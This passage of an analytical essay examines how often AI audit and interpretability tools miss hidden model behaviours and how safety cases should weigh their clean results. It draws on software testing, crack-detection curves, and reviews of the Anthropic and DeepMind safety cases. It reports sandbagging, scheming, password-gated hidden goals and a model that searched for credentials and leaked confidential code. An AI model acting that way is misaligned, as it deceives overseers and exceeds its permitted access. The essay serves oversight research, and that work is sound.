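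This is valid only if the tools' misses are independent within each class. Suppose half of the faults in class B are conspicuous, and each tool misses 12% of them. The other half are faint, and each tool misses 88% of them, so each tool still misses 50% of the class. Even if the tools' misses are independent within each half, together they miss 1.4% of the conspicuous faults and 77% of the faint ones, or 39% of the class. The probability of a fault after two clean results is then 4.7% instead of 4.0%. A miss by one tool suggests that the fault is faint, so the other tool will probably miss it too.

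Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked this out for software. If θ_A(i) and θ_B(i) are the probabilities that methods A and B miss fault i, then for a randomly chosen fault

P(both miss) = mean(θ_A) × mean(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same faults tend to be hard for both methods. When someone repeats one method, the covariance becomes the variance of θ_A, which can't be negative. Repetition is therefore less effective than multiplication implies, unless every fault is equally hard. Two different methods can do better than multiplication implies if each is good at finding what the other misses.

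The researchers tested the model on data from students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. Engineers had made these faults on real signalling projects. The analysis included 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested how the programs behaved.

| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Testing | 47.2% | 49.3% |
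| Both methods, by multiplying | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Both methods, allowing for covariance | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Reading the code twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |

In Program 2 the methods complemented each other. For instance, 94% of the testers missed a fault that only 15% of the code readers missed. The combined figures are calculated from each fault's miss rates because no student used both methods.

Sorting faults into classes helps only as far as the faults in each class are alike. When Littlewood and colleagues replaced the individual miss rates with averages for two classes of fault, they predicted that two rounds of code reading would miss 20.7% of the faults in the two programs. The individual rates gave 24.4%. For one round of each method, the averages were almost exactly right, giving 18.8% where the individual rates gave 18.9%.

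Interpretability tools can share a weakness even when they work differently. Three of the white-box tools in AuditBench rely on the same 50 questions, so all three may miss a behaviour that those questions don't bring out. Combining Petri's summaries with ordinary chat is more promising, because the two are good at finding different behaviours. For deference to users and concern for animal welfare, the success rates imply that two runs with chat alone would both miss the behaviour 27% of the time, while one run with chat and one with the summaries would both miss it about 15% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours to show a contrast, and the calculation ignores differences between the four versions of each behaviour.

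### Detection by size of fault

A single rate of 50% for class B hides the difference between obvious and faint faults. In non-destructive testing, engineers inspect metal parts for cracks without damaging them. They avoid this problem by reporting a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a crack of a given size. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) applies such curves to an AI system.

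To produce a curve, inspectors examine parts with cracks of known size, and the researchers record each as a hit or a miss. They then fit a smooth curve to the results, often a logistic one:

log(POD / (1 − POD)) = b₀ + b₁a

Here POD is the probability of detection and a is the crack size. a₉₀ is the size at which the curve reaches 90%. Because the curve is an estimate, engineers usually report a larger size, a₉₀/₉₅, at which they are 95% confident that the POD is at least 90%. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) calls this target best practice but notes that its basis is arbitrary.

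For the scanner marks in class B, the "size" of a fault could be the change, in percentage points, in how often the classifier diagnoses arthritis when the mark is added. With the invented values b₀ = −4 and b₁ = 0.1, the tool detects 12% of faults of size 20, 50% of those of size 40 and 88% of those of size 60, and a₉₀ is 62. If half of the faults in class B have size 20 and half have size 60, the average detection rate is 50%, as in the original example. After one clean result, the probability of a fault of size 60 falls from 2% to 0.3%, but that of a fault of size 20 stays at about 2%. The clean result is therefore good evidence against strong reliance on the mark but almost no evidence against weak reliance.

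The Department of Defense's handbook emphasises that such a study is meant to find the largest crack an inspection can miss, not the smallest it can find. For hit-or-miss data, it recommends at least 60 places with cracks and three times as many without, so that researchers can also estimate the false alarm rate. It warns that unrepresentative cracks can make a test "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy". Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022), in *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation*, also ask for at least ten inspectors, since one inspector's curve may not describe the others. They prefer cracks made by stressing the metal over machine-cut notches, because notches vary less than natural flaws.

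Two probability-of-detection curves are comparable only at the same false alarm rate, according to *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026). Lowering the alarm threshold is enough to raise a curve. Similarly, an AuditBench score for an agent allowed ten guesses at a behaviour without penalty would be hard to compare with one for an agent allowed a single guess.

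The method is harder to apply to models than to metal. Engineers can calculate how a crack of a given size will grow, so NASA assumes that the largest crack an inspection might miss is present and checks that the part will survive it. Nobody can calculate this for a hidden behaviour, and a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million may be the most harmful. Size alone may also not determine how hard a fault is to find. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026), the size at which an inspector began to detect flaws in welds ranged from 15 to 40 microns, largely because the welds varied in thickness. For language models, researchers would probably need separate curves for how often a behaviour appears and how strongly it affects the answer, as well as for each training method.

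### Prior probabilities and unlisted failures

Better tests can improve the detection rates in the engineer's table, but they can't supply the prior probabilities of 4%, 4% and 2%. If she had thought class C five times as likely, at 10%, the same clean result would have left a 14.4% chance of a fault instead of 5.2%. She could use other X-ray classifiers to estimate the probability of a hospital tag, if someone had examined them thoroughly. A new kind of language model may have no comparable cases, and two careful people could reasonably start from very different prior probabilities.

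The row for "no fault" is also a guess, since it includes every unlisted kind of fault. For example, some AuditBench models accidentally learned from faulty data to write the user's reply. When Sheshadri and colleagues later searched 11,060 of the agent's investigations for behaviours they hadn't planted, they found this one in 20.3%. It was common and easy to recognise, but it wasn't among the 14 behaviours the agent was supposed to find.

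The engineer can add a row for "anything else", but she would have to guess both its prior probability and the tool's detection rate.

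## How should a safety case use tools with partial coverage?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Makers of aircraft and cars now use it too, and several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for more capable models.

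### From a tool's result to a claim

Suppose our engineer writes a safety case for her knee classifier. The main claim might be that the classifier is safe enough to help radiologists at three named hospitals. In the argument, she divides this claim into smaller ones, such as that the classifier doesn't rely on hospital tags, and explains why together they support it. Her evidence includes test scores and heat maps. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even if the evidence is accurate. For instance, the X-rays she examined may not have carried any tags.

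If no heat map highlights a tag, she still has to show that heat maps usually expose a reliance on tags, that her X-rays contained tags, that she read the maps as carefully as people did in the tests, and that the hospitals will use the same version of the classifier. Each of these steps could be wrong, so each has its own defeaters. Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier AI safety case sketch for skipping such steps. The sketch put evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect them.

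Their own example needs a further step. It concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. One piece of evidence is that interpretability techniques found signs of situational awareness in fewer than X% of examples. Feakins and colleagues leave X blank because the example is an illustration, but even a real number would mean little without the tool's error rates:

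true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a tool flags 3% of examples and has a false alarm rate of 1%. If it detects 60% of real cases, about 3.4% of the examples are real cases. If it detects only 20%, about 10.5% are.

A tool can also help rebut a defeater, or supply one by revealing a fault that contradicts one of the safety case's claims. For example, good behaviour in tests supports the claim that a language model is safe, but the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Evidence from its activations that it didn't recognise them would restore some of that support.

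### How much weight can interpretability bear?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a tool that would work like a highly accurate MRI scan and fully reveal a model's inner workings. Nobody has built a tool with such nearly complete coverage, so the practical disagreement is about tools that miss some failures.

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the Deception Team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues that developers can't trust safety tests if a model can deceive the testers. The team thinks white-box tools are the more promising way to detect deception. A model might learn to deny by reflex that it is misaligned. But a model that deceives only when it won't be caught, or invents plausible excuses, probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. A white-box tool could read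 that representation without needing a trusted monitor as capable as the model.

To show the limits of questioning, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a question about physics. The model convincingly denies having this goal unless the user gives a password. But anyone who read a few of its physics answers could notice the word, so the goal is less hidden than the denials suggest. The team doesn't report whether a white-box tool could find the goal.

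The team also cites the sandbagging game, in which black-box methods failed. But harmless quirks set off the white-box probes in that game, and the best tools in AuditBench were black-box. The evidence that behavioural tests are weak is therefore better than the evidence that white-box tools are strong. The FAR.AI team accepts that a probe may fail on data unlike its training data, and calls for much larger and more varied tests.

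Some interpretability researchers doubt that either approach will become highly reliable. Their tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers usually have no known right answer to check them against. A model may also contain a long tail of odd, half-learned heuristics alongside the mechanisms that researchers can explain. They think it is especially hard to prove that something is absent, since nobody knows whether explaining 90% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%. They would still use interpretability, because a tool that is no more accurate than the other tests adds information if it makes different mistakes. A probe that takes little compute could also screen every conversation and send suspicious ones to a slower check.

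Both sides want several layers of defence. They disagree about whether deception leaves a strong signal that simple tools can read in contexts they weren't trained on. If it does, detection rates should be high across many kinds of planted deception. So far they haven't been, so the evidence favours the more cautious position for now. But its advocates also rely on a tool's mistakes being different from those of other tests, and researchers have to measure how different they are.

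In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest that several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. They argue that a suitable training method, in which two AI systems debate each other, would make a model mostly honest. This could fail if the model avoids certain highly rewarded strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. They strongly expect that ruling this out will take new white-box techniques. An interpretability tool used for this purpose would have one narrow job, which is easier to test than a general search for deception.

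Feakins and colleagues argue, more basically, that AI developers have borrowed the name of the safety case but changed the method. In established practice, engineers start the case early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. They identify hazards, remove or reduce them, and record the remaining risk for someone accountable to accept. AI developers have mostly waited until the end to write an argument that tests found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not merely because test planes didn't crash.

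A clean audit shouldn't be a developer's only evidence of safety. But AI developers have to rely more on tests of the finished product than aircraft engine makers do. Engineers can usually explain why a design decision makes an engine safer, while AI developers often can't predict which training decisions will produce a hidden behaviour.

### What Anthropic has done

In 2024, Anthropic sketched three arguments that might support a safety case for models with advanced strategic abilities. One relied on interpretability. Anthropic warned that none of the three fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

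Anthropic then tried the exercise on real models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that the company's deployed models would take actions leading to catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Bowman found that the usual division of safety arguments into capability, alignment and control didn't work well for current models.

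Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses interpretability mainly to answer a defeater. The company had to show that the model couldn't have undermined its alignment assessment, a set of tests for dangerous goals. The evidence includes the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, exercises with model organisms, and an exploratory interpretability investigation. This is a sensible use of a partial tool because the claim doesn't rest on it alone. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about the assessment's detection rate, since the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the tests.

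Anthropic's best direct evidence on that rate is the audit by Treutlein and colleagues that caught all three sabotaging models. Those models did not try to hide their sabotage, so a safety case could cite the result as evidence about detecting overt sabotage but not hidden sabotage.

White-box tools have also produced positive findings. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card (the document that accompanies a new model), lists cases in which a model searched a computer's memory for credentials or posted confidential code publicly. During such episodes, features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active. The misbehaviour was already visible in the model's actions, but the features suggest that it may not have been an innocent mistake. However, a feature's name is only an interpretation of when it is active.

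Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* comes closer to stating coverage by failure class. It considers it very unlikely that the model has unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, affecting its behaviour in general. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. This distinction is coarse but reasonable, because an assessment is more likely to catch a fault that appears everywhere.

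Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

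Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Still, the reviewers' reason for agreeing matters as much as their agreement. If the models are safe mostly because they aren't capable enough to do serious harm, the conclusion will stop holding as they become more capable, and the safety case will then need the evidence about alignment that METR found inadequate.

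### The review of DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't depend on whether the model is aligned. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Causing such harm would require both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, DeepMind argued, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

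Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for defeaters. The first step of DeepMind's argument relied on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which the reviewers define using a threshold of $1 billion. Their best counterexample is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which deployed faulty code in 2012 and lost more than $460 million, though that falls short of the threshold. These cases refute the claim about humans, which DeepMind's argument needed, but both were accidents, so they don't prove that a scheming model could cause severe harm without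 stealth.

The reviewers then asked whether the test results would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show stealth or situational awareness on these particular tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks these abilities in real use. An engineer who cites a tool's score on planted faults has the same problem, because the score supports a claim about the test more strongly than one about her own model.

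Barrett and colleagues also noted that DeepMind offered no proof that Gemini wasn't sandbagging. They concluded that black-box behavioural tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision. A white-box tool might help, but only if it can detect sandbagging. The introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues would help only a little, because the adapters reported sandbagging only about twice as often in models that sandbag as in models that don't.

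Some of this criticism may be too strict. The reviewers judged DeepMind's document by the standards for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether the company had used it for one or had written it as research. They also attribute the document's gaps to the state of the field. But even if it was written as research, they can object that DeepMind listed several defeaters and still maintained that its argument would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

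### Rules for citing a partial tool

No agreed standard covers the use of interpretability tools in AI safety cases, so the rules below are proposals. The table applies them to the knee classifier, using invented numbers.

| Failure class | Planted faults the tool found | Credit for a clean result | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a hospital's tag | 54 of 60 | Substantial | Accuracy at each hospital; answers with tags covered |
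| Relies on a scanner's mark | 30 of 60, nearly all strong | Only against strong reliance | Accuracy on X-rays from a different scanner |
| Learned from wrong labels | 0 of 60 | None | A second radiologist checks a random sample of labels |
| Anything else | Untested | None | Restricted use; monitoring of errors after release |

A safety case should state a tool's coverage separately for each failure class, and include a row for "anything else" to remind readers that unknown faults remain. No list of classes is complete. AuditBench, for example, reports that some of its own models had a behaviour nobody had planned. A neat table could still make readers overconfident, but a general statement such as "interpretability found no problems" has the same gaps and hides them.

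For each class, the case should cite detection rates on varied planted failures, together with the false alarm rate and the uncertainty. In the table, 54 out of 60 is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 95%. The main objection is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones. This is a good reason to discount a rate, but without any rate, a clean result can't be weighed at all. Planting faults in different ways also shows how much the rate depends on how they were planted, as it did for scaffolded text completion in AuditBench. An auditor who doesn't know how a fault would have entered her model should plan for the lowest rate.

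A safety case should give no weight to a tool's clean result for faults outside the tool's coverage. In theory this wastes information, since even a poor tool might detect an occasional fault. But without measured rates, nobody knows whether a clean result makes a fault more or less likely. Suppose a tool detects 5% of faults in some class. If it flags 1% of sound models, a clean result lowers the odds of a fault by about 4%. If it flags 10%, a clean result raises the odds by about 6%. An engineer who ignores changes this small loses very little information and avoids presenting them as reassurance.

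Positive findings deserve different treatment, even when they come from a weak tool. A sparse autoencoder that misses most hidden behaviours may still reveal one, and an investigator can check it by other means. Weak tools raise many false alarms, and a developer who had to halt a release for each of them would soon stop using the tools, so the rule should require an investigation rather than a halt. The engineer records the finding as a defeater, writes down what check would settle it, and keeps both in the safety case after she has resolved it. If a heat map highlights a tag, for instance, she covers the tag on many X-rays and sees whether the answers change. She should also list every tool she ran, so that she can't leave out the ones that raised an alarm. In the sandbagging game, the investigators might have reached the fine-tuning test sooner if they had been required to follow up the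 probes that pointed to Cedar.

A safety case needs other evidence for the classes of failure that the tool doesn't cover. For wrong labels, the engineer could ask a second radiologist to check 300 randomly chosen training images. If all 300 labels are right, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the labels in the whole set are wrong, assuming the radiologist recognises any errors.

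Some classes of failure have no good alternative, however. A language model might have a harmful behaviour with a trigger so rare that neither tools nor ordinary testing would reveal it. The developer then has to limit what the failure could do. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time before the developer resets everything, which allows their safety case to tolerate some errors. If a developer can't limit the harm, somebody accountable has to accept the remaining risk openly or decide against deployment. A clean result from a tool that doesn't cover the class should not influence that decision.

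Finally, the case should state the conditions that void a result. The engineer's heat maps apply to one version of her classifier, used on X-rays like those she examined. If she retrains it, or if a fourth hospital wants to use it, she needs new heat maps. Language models require more conditions, because giving a model a memory or access to software can change what it does. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind's case covered only Gemini itself or also Gemini with such additions. Training a model against a tool may also weaken the tool's signal, so such training should void any detection rate measured beforehand.

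Developers already use some limits of this kind. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic extended its conclusions to future models only within a specified scope. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers models as of 15 July, before it released Claude Opus 5. Barrett and colleagues also ask for an explanation of what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. They point out that DeepMind's case relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to give them.

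Models change so often that a strict version of this rule might void every safety case before anyone finished it. One round of the DeepMind review took four person-months. But a change rarely affects all the evidence, so attaching the conditions to each piece of evidence, rather than to the whole case, shows the engineer what she has to repeat. If she retrains her classifier on the same X-rays, she has to repeat the heat maps and the accuracy tests, but the radiologist's check of the labels still stands. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the result for scanner marks lapses first.
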